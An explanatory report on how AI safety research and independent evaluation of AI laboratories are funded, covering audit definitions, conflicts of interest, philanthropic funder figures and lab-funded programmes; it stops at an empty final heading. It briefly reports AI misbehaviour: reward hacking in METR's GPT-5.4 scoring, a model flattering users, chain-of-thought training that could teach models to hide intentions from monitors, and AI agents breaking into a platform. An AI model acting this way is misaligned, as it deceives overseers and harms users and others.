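# Who Pays for AI Safety Research and Independent AI Auditing

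## How AI safety work is paid for and what an audit is

AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, either through misuse or by acting in ways nobody intended. A smaller field has grown alongside it, in which outside organisations test new models, often before release. A few also check whether the companies that build the models keep their own safety promises. These companies, commonly called laboratories, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They pay for some of this work, and philanthropists, investors and governments pay for the rest.

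Who pays for safety work matters most when the work is reviewing a company. A reviewer who depends on that company for income or access to its models has a conflict of interest, meaning a tie that could bias their judgement or reasonably appear to.

### Research, evaluation, audit and standards

Safety research looks for knowledge and methods that apply to many AI systems. For example, METR, a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools), investigates whether anyone could detect and contain agent actions that no human intended. An evaluation is a narrower test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. For instance, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio uses the Virology Capabilities Test to measure a model's practical knowledge of work with viruses.

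The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) cites the international guideline ISO 19011, which defines an audit as a documented, independent process of gathering evidence and judging how far "the audit criteria are fulfilled". An auditor has to say whether the company did what a law, an industry norm or its own policy requires, while an evaluator can just report a score. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) therefore requires an audit to have formal access and a stated outcome, such as pass or fail. For the most capable models, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds that the auditor must work from non-public information.

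By that definition, hardly any audits of laboratories exist. Brundage and colleagues write that auditing in their full sense has not yet begun, but they count METR's review of an Anthropic report among the first cases at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. In that report, Anthropic assessed the risk of sabotage by its own models. METR examined the company's method, test results and descriptions of safeguards. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which also tests models, considers the science too young for an evaluation to certify that a system is safe.

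Standards set the criteria that auditors check against. AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for independent third-party evaluation, including sufficient access and disclosure of funding. METR, SecureBio and six other organisations founded the forum in December 2025. Government bodies write standards too. NIST, the American standards agency, has invited comment on an outline called *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing*. The companies under review also help write standards. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* sets out what the company thinks evaluators should disclose about their tests. If a standard is weak, even an honest audit reveals little. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a company that claims only to have "thought about safety" before a release. An auditor could confirm the claim, but the public would learn almost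 nothing.

### First-, second- and third-party checks

A first-party check is one that a company carries out on itself. The meanings of "second-party" and "third-party" vary. In manufacturing, ANSI explains, a second-party audit is typically a customer's inspection of its supplier. Writers on AI use the term differently. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) uses "second-party" for contractors to the developer and reserves "third-party" for organisations that have no contract with it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes the same distinction but calls the hired auditor "external". *Outsider Oversight* (2022) notes that some people would call a hired consultant a third party.

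AI laboratories tend to apply the label "third party" broadly. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) uses the term "third party assessments" for work that the company offers to pay for, under agreements that list the assessor as "Supplier". But a rule against any contract between assessor and laboratory would be too strict. Anyone who tests an unreleased model has to sign a confidentiality agreement, so the rule would disqualify even evaluators that refuse the laboratory's money.

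A more workable distinction is whom the checker works for. A second-party checker is a contractor for the laboratory, while a third-party checker is independent of it, even if the checker has signed terms of access. Some evaluators fit neither category neatly because they take a fee from the laboratory but keep control of their methods and report.

### What each form of money gives the payer

Grant-makers can use grants to choose which topics researchers work on. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, issued a call for proposals on testing AI capabilities because it thought such tests were not on track to fill the role that governments and companies expected of them. How much a grant-maker decides varies from grant to grant. For example, the *Funders* page of Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, lists money from Coefficient Giving for both general support and a single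 project, a public tracker of data centres.

A laboratory employee who makes a donation is formally owed nothing in return, but the donor's position is a problem because many people in the field hold equity (part-ownership) in a laboratory. METR was once open to such gifts, as its founder Elizabeth Barnes wrote, so long as they did not come from senior decision-makers and made up less than half of its funding. It now refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction.

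In the client-pays model, the company under review chooses its reviewer and pays them a service fee. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and the payment never depends on the results. SecureBio asks companies to cover its costs for some assessments, takes no payment for others, and discloses which in its public reports. Epoch AI, whose clients have included OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants do, so that it does not subsidise its clients.

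An investor who buys equity in a for-profit auditor gets a share of its profit and often a say in how it is run. The investor's return depends on the auditor winning and keeping clients.

Compute credits are free or discounted use of models or computing power, given in place of cash. METR has accepted no funding from AI companies, but it uses a significant volume of free tokens, the units in which laboratories measure use of their models. The laboratory receives no formal rights in exchange, but it can stop the supply, and Barnes named free model access as one reason METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

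When public budgets fund AI safety work, ministers and legislators can choose which topics and institutions to support, but they don't profit from it. Taxes pay for UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Governments also buy services from outside organizations. For example, the European AI Office has a small contract with METR for technical assistance.

### One evaluation, from commission to publication

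None of these payments openly buys a finding, but influence could still enter at several points in an evaluation. Suppose a laboratory has almost finished a new model and wants an outside view on whether it could help a novice produce a dangerous virus. A nonprofit evaluator funded by grants agrees to test it. The laboratory is the host because it controls the model and everything the evaluator needs to study it.

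1. The laboratory decides whether to invite anyone, whom, and when. Participation is largely voluntary. In the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the laboratories' industry body describes developers as engaging assessors "at the times and depths" most likely to yield useful results.

2. Someone has to fix the question. The donor may have done so already, by paying for work on biology and not on cyberattacks. The laboratory can also limit the job to a review of its own tests. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, on the ground that few outsiders had the infrastructure to repeat its experiments. The reviewers' comments changed the final method, and OpenAI published reasons for rejecting the advice it did not take.

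3. The parties settle payment: a fee, credits or nothing. Even where a fee does not depend on the result, Brundage and colleagues point out, the evaluator may believe that future work does.

4. The evaluator signs a confidentiality agreement. In the excerpts that OpenAI has published, confidential information covers the evaluator's own work product and also the terms of the agreement, so readers of a report may never learn the conditions behind it.

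5. The host chooses what the evaluator can see. Most evaluators can only send a model questions and read its answers. If the laboratory provides only the version with safeguards, the evaluator may be unable to tell whether the model lacks dangerous knowledge or merely declines to share it. An embedded evaluator, who works inside the laboratory with access to internal systems and staff, can see far more but depends on the host for all of it.

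6. Time and computing power set a ceiling on the result. When UK AISI raised the budget in one set of cyber tests from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59 percent and was still climbing, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). A laboratory that is stingy with either can make its model look safer than it is.

7. The evaluator builds the harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and the chance to retry. OpenAI advises evaluators on how to draw out its models' best performance and asks those who test capabilities to run at least a baseline in Codex, its own coding tool. This can correct a real error, because a clumsy harness understates what a model can do. It also gives the company under test a hand in the method.

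8. Scoring calls for judgement. METR's first-pass result for GPT-5.4 implied that the model could complete tasks that take a human about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some successes were reward hacking, meaning shortcuts that earn credit without the intended work, and after METR excluded them the estimate fell to about 6 hours. METR had good grounds for the correction. But where one decision can halve a headline figure, an evaluator's hopes for the next invitation or the next grant could tilt it, and not always the same way: a laboratory may prefer a reassuring number and a donor worried about catastrophe an alarming one.

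9. The laboratory reads the draft. Under OpenAI's published terms the evaluator must obtain written approval before any publication or disclosure, which the company says serves to protect confidential information and check facts. SecureBio lets developers point out confidential business information but gives them no authority to remove unfavourable findings, and it states whether any redaction affects its conclusions.

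10. Somebody tells the public. The laboratory may summarise the findings in its system card, the document that describes a new model and its risks, and such cards do not always name the evaluator. SecureBio publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's, where disclosure is appropriate, so that nobody takes its results out of context.

11. Both payer and host decide whether to continue. The donor can renew the grant or let it lapse, and the laboratory can offer or withhold the next model. Brundage and colleagues see in this an implicit pressure to avoid findings that might endanger access.

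A donor influences safety research mainly by choosing the question and deciding whether to renew the funding, while the laboratory can influence almost every step in between. An evaluator can avoid much of the laboratory's influence by testing the released product without asking permission, but the results then come too late to warn anyone before release. The laboratory also still controls the evaluator's account. Kevin Klyman and colleagues reviewed seven developers' policies for Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) and found that none fully protected good-faith outside testers. Terms of service often prohibited the tests, and companies sometimes suspended researchers who reported flaws.

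### The history up to 2024

Before 2025, outside organisations relied on very few donors. In one stark example, Epoch AI's list of gifts of $70,000 or more totals about $13.4 million for 2022 to 2024, and Open Philanthropy gave $13.2 million of that. A single decision by Open Philanthropy could have closed Epoch AI, although one nonprofit cannot represent the whole field.

The laboratories did most testing themselves, with their own staff and money. OpenAI began supporting outside evaluations of unreleased models in 2023, starting with GPT-4. In July of that year, prominent AI companies promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. More than a year later, Klyman and colleagues judged that the companies had kept this promise unevenly. In March 2024, over 350 researchers and advocates asked for protection for outside testers in an open letter. At a summit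 in Seoul that year, governments agreed to link their AI safety institutes in a network, and 16 companies signed safety commitments.

Evaluation still depended mostly on the laboratories' own judgement. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes an October 2024 workshop at which Rumman Chowdhury of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence called it standard practice that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

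### Four views on who should pay

Some people think the laboratories should pay for safety research and evaluation, as they already do in part. Others want donations to support the auditors, with no money from the companies under review. A third view is that auditors should charge clients and raise capital from investors. A fourth is that the public should pay, or at least set the terms, through taxes, legal mandates or a pooled fund. A pooled fund collects money from several payers and distributes it through a body that no single payer controls. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes one, called the AI Assessment Fund, which the laboratories would pay into.

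## Where philanthropic money for AI safety goes

Donations are the main private alternative to AI companies' own money for funding outside checks on those companies. In 2025, most philanthropic money for AI safety came from Coefficient Giving. It is still by far the largest funder in 2026, but the other funders' combined giving is growing faster. One new funder, the OpenAI Foundation, is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI.

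### The sums for 2025 and 2026

Manifund, a platform where donors fund projects publicly, keeps a running list of the field's main funders. The table gives figures, in millions of dollars, from the 1 November 2026 edition of Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Many of the figures are the compilers' best guesses. The 2026 column adds what funders have already granted to what they expect to grant by the end of the year.

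| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) | How it chooses grantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Mostly its own search, plus open calls on set topics |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | No application route for AI safety work |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Recommends grants to wealthy donors; mostly its own search |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | Mostly its own search; answers few proposals |
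| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 | Its own search; no unsolicited requests |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Part-time recommenders assess applications |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Part-time evaluators assess applications |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | 15 | 40 | No open application; aims at urgent gaps |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Calls for proposals, mainly academic |
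| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | Short applications, decisions within days or weeks |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | 10 | Rolling applications from individuals and new groups |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 | Public proposals; individuals with their own budgets |
| Transformative AI Fund | 1 | 4 | Rolling applications for early-stage work |
| Total | about 566 | about 1,852 | |

Coefficient's share was 72 percent in 2025 (409 out of 566) and would be 54 percent in 2026 (1,000 out of 1,852). Economists often measure concentration by adding up the squares of participants' shares. Dividing 1 by that sum gives the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same concentration, which is 1.8 for 2025 and 3.0 for 2026.

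Coefficient's giving is growing too, to about 2.4 times its 2025 level, but the other funders' combined total is rising much faster, from about $157 million to $852 million. Nearly half of the fall in Coefficient's share comes from the $250 million that Manifund expects the OpenAI Foundation to give. Without that money, Coefficient's share in 2026 would be 62 percent.

Some of these funds share a donor. Coefficient's largest partner is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz is also paying $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round and pledged about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), by Alexander Berger, reports that the organization also directed over $200 million from other donors in 2025, across all its causes.

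An evaluator with a large budget has fewer funding options than the table's 13 rows. Coefficient's grants go up to $160 million and Macroscopic's up to $15 million, but the biggest recommendation in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round was about $2 million. The Transformative AI Fund rarely gives more than $300,000. A nonprofit that needs tens of millions of dollars would probably have to get a grant from Coefficient or combine grants from several other large funders.

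### Why the totals are rough

Some money appears in the table twice. Coefficient supports BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that also makes small grants. AISTOF, which pools money from several donors, makes some of its grants through Manifund. The Long-Term Future Fund, the predecessor of the Transformative AI Fund, is spending most of its remaining money through Lightcone Commons. Even if Coefficient had paid for every BlueDot grant, these overlaps would come to about $17 million, less than 1 percent of the 2026 total.

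The overlap may be larger for Lightcone Commons. At its launch in July, its organisers listed tentative contributions of about $24 million. They now expect to distribute $45 million and no longer publish most of the individual amounts, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the rest already appears under another funder's name.

The funders also define the field differently. Manifund describes Coefficient Giving's $1 billion as money for catastrophic risks in general, and a Coefficient recruitment page gave around $1 billion as the expected total for AI and biosecurity together. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, which Coefficient published in September 2026, gives a higher figure. Coefficient now expects to commit over $1 billion to AI safety, security and fieldbuilding alone, and counts more than $150 million for biosecurity separately.

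The 2025 figure may be too high for the same reason. Manifund's $409 million for Coefficient includes $85 million from a fund for catastrophic risks of all kinds, while Coefficient reports $351 million for its AI work that year. Using the lower number would reduce Coefficient's share of the 2025 total from 72 to 69 percent. Macroscopic's $100 million is also an upper limit for everything it supports, including animal welfare.

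Timing adds a bigger uncertainty, because Coefficient reports commitments and some of its largest grants run for years. Its grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research, a technical research group, covers two years, and its $68 million for Epoch AI covers three. Longview's $200 million was a target in hiring materials that it has since taken down. For AISTOF, Manifund's table lists $40 million on the basis of private communications, but the estimate in Manifund's own grants database is $25 million. The Navigation Fund once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund thinks this did not materialise.

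Forecasts have also been too low. In March, Berger warned that Coefficient's AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026, but by September it was on track to nearly triple. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute $14 million to $28 million in its main 2026 round and recommended $63 million.

The table leaves out some funding. It has no 2025 figure for Astralis, which distributed more than $30 million in its first 18 months. It also omits the Future of Life Institute's eight grants for 2025, worth $7.1 million, and all grants from Founders Pledge. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* reports that its fund for catastrophic risks directed over $1 million to AI projects in that period. These omissions are too small to change the ranking at the top. The 54 percent is best read as about half, if the newer funders do what they plan.

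### How the funders choose

Most philanthropic money for AI safety is not open to general applications. The six funders in the table that accept them account for about $142 million of the expected 2026 total, less than 8 percent. Coefficient finds most of its grantees through its own research, and its staff often help create organisations they think should exist. It also publishes calls for proposals on particular topics, and in September it launched Project Tailwind, a search for people to start new AI safety organisations, with funding from $200,000 to more than $200 million.

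A typical Coefficient Giving grant in this area now needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. Twelve days after a first conversation, Coefficient approved an initial $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. Such speed is valuable when AI models change every few months, but an evaluator's budget may depend on the judgement of two people.

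Coefficient regards staff time as the main limit on its work. Its recruitment post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* estimates that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. This shortage probably favours groups that Coefficient already knows. Berger writes that helping to create a new grantee takes far more labour per dollar at first, although the effort can prove worthwhile later.

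Berger also sees a risk in a funder pursuing its own strategy too firmly. In the 2025 letter, Coefficient Giving warns against fitting grantees into the funder's vision "almost like subcontractors". Doing so would add to the influence donors already have over which questions an evaluator asks.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund spreads decisions among more people, but its procedure is complicated. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* describes how twelve recommenders in three groups studied the applications. For each application, a recommender specified a marginal utility function, meaning how much good they would expect from each additional dollar. The funder, the investor Jaan Tallinn, specified similar functions for how far to defer to each recommender. Software used all these inputs to simulate many ways of delegating the money, and Tallinn could make final adjustments.

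This method lets a minority of recommenders support an application that most would pass over, and organizations that work on standards benefited in 2025. The main group of six recommenders gave nothing to SaferAI, which rates how AI companies manage risk, or to the AI Standards Lab, which helps draft standards. SaferAI got almost all of its $311,000 from the three-member "Freedom" group, and the AI Standards Lab got its $328,000 from that group and the three-member "Fairness" group.

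Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a second funder in 2026, and the process ran less smoothly. Ethan Ashkie, who heads the company that runs the process, acknowledged confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators. Some applications that evaluators had recommended did not go forward. The company asked nine outside organisations for non-binding opinions on 30 to 35 disputed grants. It has named four of them, three of which had received recommendations in the 2025 round. This kind of conflict of interest is common in a small field, where the people who know the work best often compete for the same money.

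Lightcone Commons uses a similar process with 15 confirmed evaluators and aims for a round every month. It also lets invited "direct grantors" make some grants immediately on their own authority. Manifund goes further and gives individuals, whom it calls regrantors, their own budgets. According to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, 22 regrantors have made 331 grants totaling $5.1 million. BlueDot decides on its smallest grants in about five days on average.

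Other funders restrict who may give or what they support. Astralis pools money from more than a dozen donors and accepts none from major AI companies or their employees. It focuses on Asia and Europe and is considering whether to fund oversight of AI companies. Longview advises donors who give at least $1 million a year. Schmidt Sciences funds academic research through calls for proposals, but as of 1 November it had not announced winners for any of its three 2026 calls on AI safety.

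### What the OpenAI Foundation has promised and published

Manifund estimates that the OpenAI Foundation will give $250 million for AI safety in 2026. In June the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants under its AI resilience programme, and planned to invest over $1 billion across all its programmes within a year. AI resilience covers defences against biological and cyber threats, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people, so only part of the programme's money would go to safety research or evaluation in the usual sense.

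By late September the Foundation had announced seven commitments worth $815 million across all programmes, according to the news outlet Inside Philanthropy, as cited by Manifund. It had approved grant agreements for over $750 million and paid out nearly $200 million. The Foundation's $1 billion goal refers to approved agreements, so it could meet the goal long before recipients have the money.

As of 1 November, the OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of the AI resilience grants it was finalising in June. It has given much more detail about its other work. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets and described some of the projects. In October, *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) named 163 community nonprofits that will share $50 million. The Rockefeller Foundation has also announced a $50 million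 partnership with the OpenAI Foundation to improve city services.

Without a list for AI resilience, outsiders can't tell whether the Foundation funds evaluators or how much it gives them. This matters more than it would for most donors because an evaluator it funded would be taking money from a part-owner of OpenAI. The programme is also at an early stage. Only three members of its team were publicly known in November, and the Foundation was still recruiting a programme officer for AI model safety.

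### How much reaches evaluators, auditors and standards work

Sorting publicly listed grants by what each recipient mainly does gives a rough estimate of how much philanthropic money pays for checking AI systems and companies. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, which totalled $34.33 million, suits this method because the fund published an amount for nearly every organisation.

Four recipients mainly evaluate models, monitor laboratories or work on standards: METR ($548,000), AI Lab Watch ($371,000), the AI Standards Lab ($328,000) and SaferAI ($311,000). Together they were due to receive $1.56 million, or 4.5 percent. The round's three largest recommendations each exceeded that sum and went to the AI Futures Project (which forecasts AI progress), the AI Policy Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Sixteen organisations that work mainly on policy or advocacy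 were due to receive about $9.9 million, or 29 percent.

Including three groups that test AI systems alongside other work (SecureBio, Palisade Research and FAR.AI) would raise the total to $4.36 million, or 12.7 percent. That total overstates spending on evaluation, because these grants were for general support and the recipients could spend them on any of their work. Counting only organisations that have carried out something close to an audit would leave just METR, at 1.6 percent.

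These percentages are based on recommended grants, and some of the money depended on other donors. The fund offered $428,000 of METR's $548,000 as a matching pledge, payable only if others gave too. Across the four organisations in the narrow count, 41 percent of the money was conditional in this way. Tallinn's fund uses matching pledges partly to make grantees less dependent on a single donor. That is a sensible aim for an evaluator, but the pledges make an evaluator's income harder to predict.

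If the same proportions held for all the funders in the table, evaluation and standards work would have received between $26 million and $72 million in 2025. This is a large extrapolation from a fund that supplied about 6 percent of the year's total, and the classification of a single grantee's funding could change it substantially. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), the nonprofit reports commitments from Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and others for technical research, fellowships, events and a new team that will develop ways to verify AI developers' safety claims. Counting all of that money as evaluation would more than double the lower estimate.

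Coefficient Giving's spending would be the real test, but its public database is too incomplete for a reliable count. In mid-October the database listed about $287 million in 2026 grants from the two relevant funds, while Coefficient reports committing $352 million to AI work in August alone. The database omits the grants to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, to Redwood and to Tsimerman's institute. These total at least $240 million, about as much as all the 2026 grants listed for Coefficient's main AI fund. The 2025 records are also incomplete. They include only 189 grants for the whole AI fund, although Coefficient's technical safety team made more than 200 that year.

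The large grants that Coefficient has described suggest that research gets most of the money. Its September post covers four: $160 million for Resolution, more than $70 million for Redwood, $68 million for Epoch AI and $10 million for Tsimerman's institute. None is mainly for auditing. Epoch AI builds benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, so its grant, 22 percent of the four grants' total, could count as evaluation under a broad definition. Coefficient chose these examples to illustrate its ambitions, so they are not a fair sample of its grants.

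Even a complete list of grants, sorted by recipient, would misclassify some of the work. When AI agents broke into the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two main outside groups, as Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Redwood's chief scientist helped conduct an independent investigation. The list would record Coefficient's grant to Redwood as research, although the grant also supports people who can be called on to check a laboratory after an accident.

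Manifund's database, Trace, is broader than any single funder's list, with over 4,900 grants from more than 800 funders, but it cannot settle the question either. AI assigns most of its subject labels, and Manifund enters its own best guesses for funders that do not report their donations. For example, it has itemised only 9 percent of AISTOF's estimated giving. Because the records are so uneven, a total for evaluation grants would look more precise than it is.

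Evaluation, monitoring and standards work therefore probably gets between a twentieth and an eighth of philanthropic money for AI safety, and audits in the strict sense get perhaps 1 or 2 percent. The lower end is more likely for 2026 because the three Coefficient grants known to be missing all went mainly to research.

Some funders have supported evaluations and inspections more directly. The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund invited proposals on evaluating AI agents, among other topics, and awarded more than $5 million to 11 grantees in the round described in *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. That fund now appears to be winding down. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has since announced a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting independently supervised inspections between laboratories to look for security risks before a model's release. To win it, inspectors will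 need the laboratories to grant them access. Even the minimum prize would be more than three times what the fund's 2025 round recommended for METR, AI Lab Watch, the AI Standards Lab and SaferAI combined.

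## The case for laboratories funding safety research and evaluation

Laboratories could pay for more of the safety work that donors now fund. The argument for this is strong for research but weaker for evaluation, because a laboratory that tests its own model profits when the model passes.

### Why laboratories should pay

A laboratory has the unreleased model, the computing power to run it and the staff who trained it. For these reasons, the Frontier Model Forum argues that outside assessments can complement a company's internal safety work but not replace it. Outsiders struggle even to repeat a laboratory's tests, because they need a nearly identical version of the model, the exact prompts and scoring rules, and a lot of computing time. The company may withhold some of this to protect trade secrets. The Forum adds that few outside organisations can yet do such work rigorously and securely.

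Some faults are visible only from inside a laboratory. In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded the chain of thought of some released models during training. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and safety staff read it for signs of planned misbehaviour. If training rewards or penalises that text, the model may learn to write reasoning that only looks harmless. In its survey reply for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had fixed the faulty part of the training process and had found no clear evidence of damage. An outsider who could only send questions to the finished model would probably never have noticed the error.

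Researchers inside a laboratory can also take their findings straight to the people who decide how its models are trained and released. An academic who finds a dangerous flaw can publish it, but only the company can change the training, delay a release or withdraw a model. In 2025 OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o after finding that it flattered users too much. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety, after a wave of incidents in 2026 in which models acted against their developers' intentions.

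Fairness is another reason for laboratories to pay. Under the "polluter pays" principle, whoever creates a risk should bear the cost of reducing it, because people who can pass that cost to others tend to create too much risk. A donor who pays for tests that a company needs before a release is subsidising the product. But the principle covers only who should pay, and doesn't give the company a right to choose the tester or decide what the results mean. A tax on laboratories or a compulsory pooled fund would satisfy it as well as an in-house safety department would.

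### What laboratories and suppliers fund

The table lists the main programmes that support people outside the companies, as Manifund and two editions of the Future of Life Institute's index describe them.

| Payer | Programme | What it offers | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Superalignment Fast Grants (2023) | $10 million for technical research | Past round |
| Frontier Model Forum | AI Safety Fund (October 2023) | Over $10 million | Apparently winding down |
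| Anthropic | Initiative for third-party evaluations (July 2024) | Funding to develop new evaluations | One-off |
| OpenAI | Share of the UK's Alignment Project (February 2026) | $7.5 million, in a fund of over £27 million | Committed |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Researcher access programmes | Usually up to $1,000 in credits each | Running |
| Mercor | AI Safety Fund (September 2026) | $5 million | Open to applications |
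| Nvidia | UK research on the safety and security of AI agents (October 2026) | Computing power that it values at $250 million | Spread over five years |

The cash in the table totals about $32.5 million since 2023, roughly a fifth of the $160 million that Coefficient Giving committed to Resolution alone. The true total is higher, because the table has no amount for Anthropic's initiative and leaves out fellowships and fees to evaluators. The Future of Life Institute also lists a Google DeepMind fund worth $5 million to $15 million a year, but its source is a third-party grants directory. In 2026, Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences and others jointly offered up to $10 million for research on systems of several AI agents.

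Anthropic's 2024 initiative came closest to paying for independent evaluation. It funded outside groups to develop tests of advanced capabilities and was meant to let them share the tests with governments, researchers and other laboratories. A test that anyone can use is more useful to the public than a private report to one company. However, a one-off programme cannot keep an evaluator in business.

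The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund shows how easily this kind of support can fade. A separate organisation, the Meridian Institute, administered the fund until it announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Forum, the companies' own industry body, has managed the fund directly since then, with no intermediary between it and the recipients. It announced its latest grantees in December 2025 and had named no others by the end of October 2026. It plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects aimed at urgent bottlenecks.

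UK AISI created the Alignment Project as a pooled fund for independent research on making AI systems act as people intend. Its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and philanthropic funders such as Schmidt Sciences. OpenAI's $7.5 million would be about a fifth of the fund at an exchange rate of $1.35 to the pound. A researcher funded by the project depends less on OpenAI's approval than one funded directly by the company.

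Suppliers to the AI industry have now promised more than the laboratories have, if Nvidia's valuation of its offer is right. The offer averages $50 million a year, but in computing power rather than cash, which may cost Nvidia much less to provide than customers would pay for it. Mercor, which recruits experts to help train AI models, will cover researchers' hours, model use and the time of experts from its platform. Applicants must be based in the United States or Britain, and start-ups that compete with Mercor by selling AI training data are not eligible. Neither company would be paying for an evaluation of its own frontier model, so the conflict of interest is milder than a laboratory's, although both earn more when laboratories grow.

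Laboratories also train new researchers. Anthropic's fellowship provides funding and four months of mentorship on topics such as interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind mentor participants in MATS, an independent training programme. These schemes help a field that is short of people, but they also steer newcomers towards questions that interest the laboratories, and probably towards jobs there.

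All of this is voluntary, and few companies take part. The institute found no grant or mentorship programme for outside safety researchers at six of the nine companies it graded: Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral. However, four of the six release models anyone can download, which lets researchers study them without permission.

### What is known about in-house spending

The laboratories' largest contribution is almost certainly the salaries and computing power they provide for their own safety teams, but it is also the hardest to measure. The Future of Life Institute asked companies how many full-time technical staff worked mainly on safety research. Five companies completed at least part of the survey, and only Z.ai gave a number, "10+", for a team that works on immediate product safety. OpenAI named eight teams and projects, and Anthropic and Meta also listed teams, but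 none of the three gave headcounts. Even full answers would not have shown what the companies spend, because the question was only about staff.

Published papers give a rough idea of which companies do the most safety research. The institute counted technical safety publications from 2023 to May 2026 and found 46 from Anthropic, 40 from Google DeepMind, 28 from OpenAI, 9 from Meta, 4 from Alibaba Cloud and none from the other four companies. The top three produced 90 percent of the 127 papers. Paper counts are a poor guide to spending, since one large experiment may use more computing power than ten small ones and some safety work is too sensitive to publish.

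A dollar total for safety spending would be useful only with a definition of what counts. A filter that blocks questions about weapons protects the public, but it also protects the product and the company's reputation. If a laboratory counted all such work, it could report a large safety budget while spending little on research into long-term dangers. It can also be unclear whose spending counts as the company's. When the institute asked whether OpenAI had a plan to keep very advanced AI safe, OpenAI's answer included donations the OpenAI Foundation planned to make.

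### How the conflict of interest arises

When a laboratory funds general research, the main danger is that it neglects topics that are awkward for the company. The conflict of interest is more serious when its staff decide whether a new model is safe enough to release, because the company then controls every stage of the decision.

The company first chooses which risks its staff will test for and lists them in its safety framework, the policy that sets out how it will handle dangerous capabilities. Staff may never look for a danger that isn't on the list. The company also judges whether the list is complete. For example, one of the eight main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that the company's own analysis of possible threats is sufficient.

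The laboratory also sets the thresholds its own models are judged against. Between its previous risk report and the August 2026 one, Anthropic changed two thresholds, one for AI that automates AI research and one for biological and chemical weapons. Either change may have been an improvement, but the company can move the thresholds it has to respect. The Future of Life Institute says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause unilaterally if their models came close to a danger limit. Some of them now make a pause conditional on what competitors do.

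The company then interprets the results and decides what to publish. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence, but the company's leaders can overrule it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both told the institute that they have the final say over what the documents released with their models include about outside tests. The institute campaigns on AI risk and is not neutral, but here it was publishing the companies' own replies.

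Finally, the company gains from the release. A delay costs it revenue and may let a competitor get ahead, while the harm a delay might prevent is uncertain and would fall mostly on other people.

These incentives can distort the outcome without anyone lying. A manager can choose a slightly narrower question, or interpret an ambiguous result in the way that allows work to continue. The science is immature, which leaves a lot of room for such choices. Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report how their models score on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training made a model safer or just taught it to do well on the test. A biased tester would have much less room to influence the result if these tests were as well understood as pressure tests on boilers.

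### How the laboratories answer

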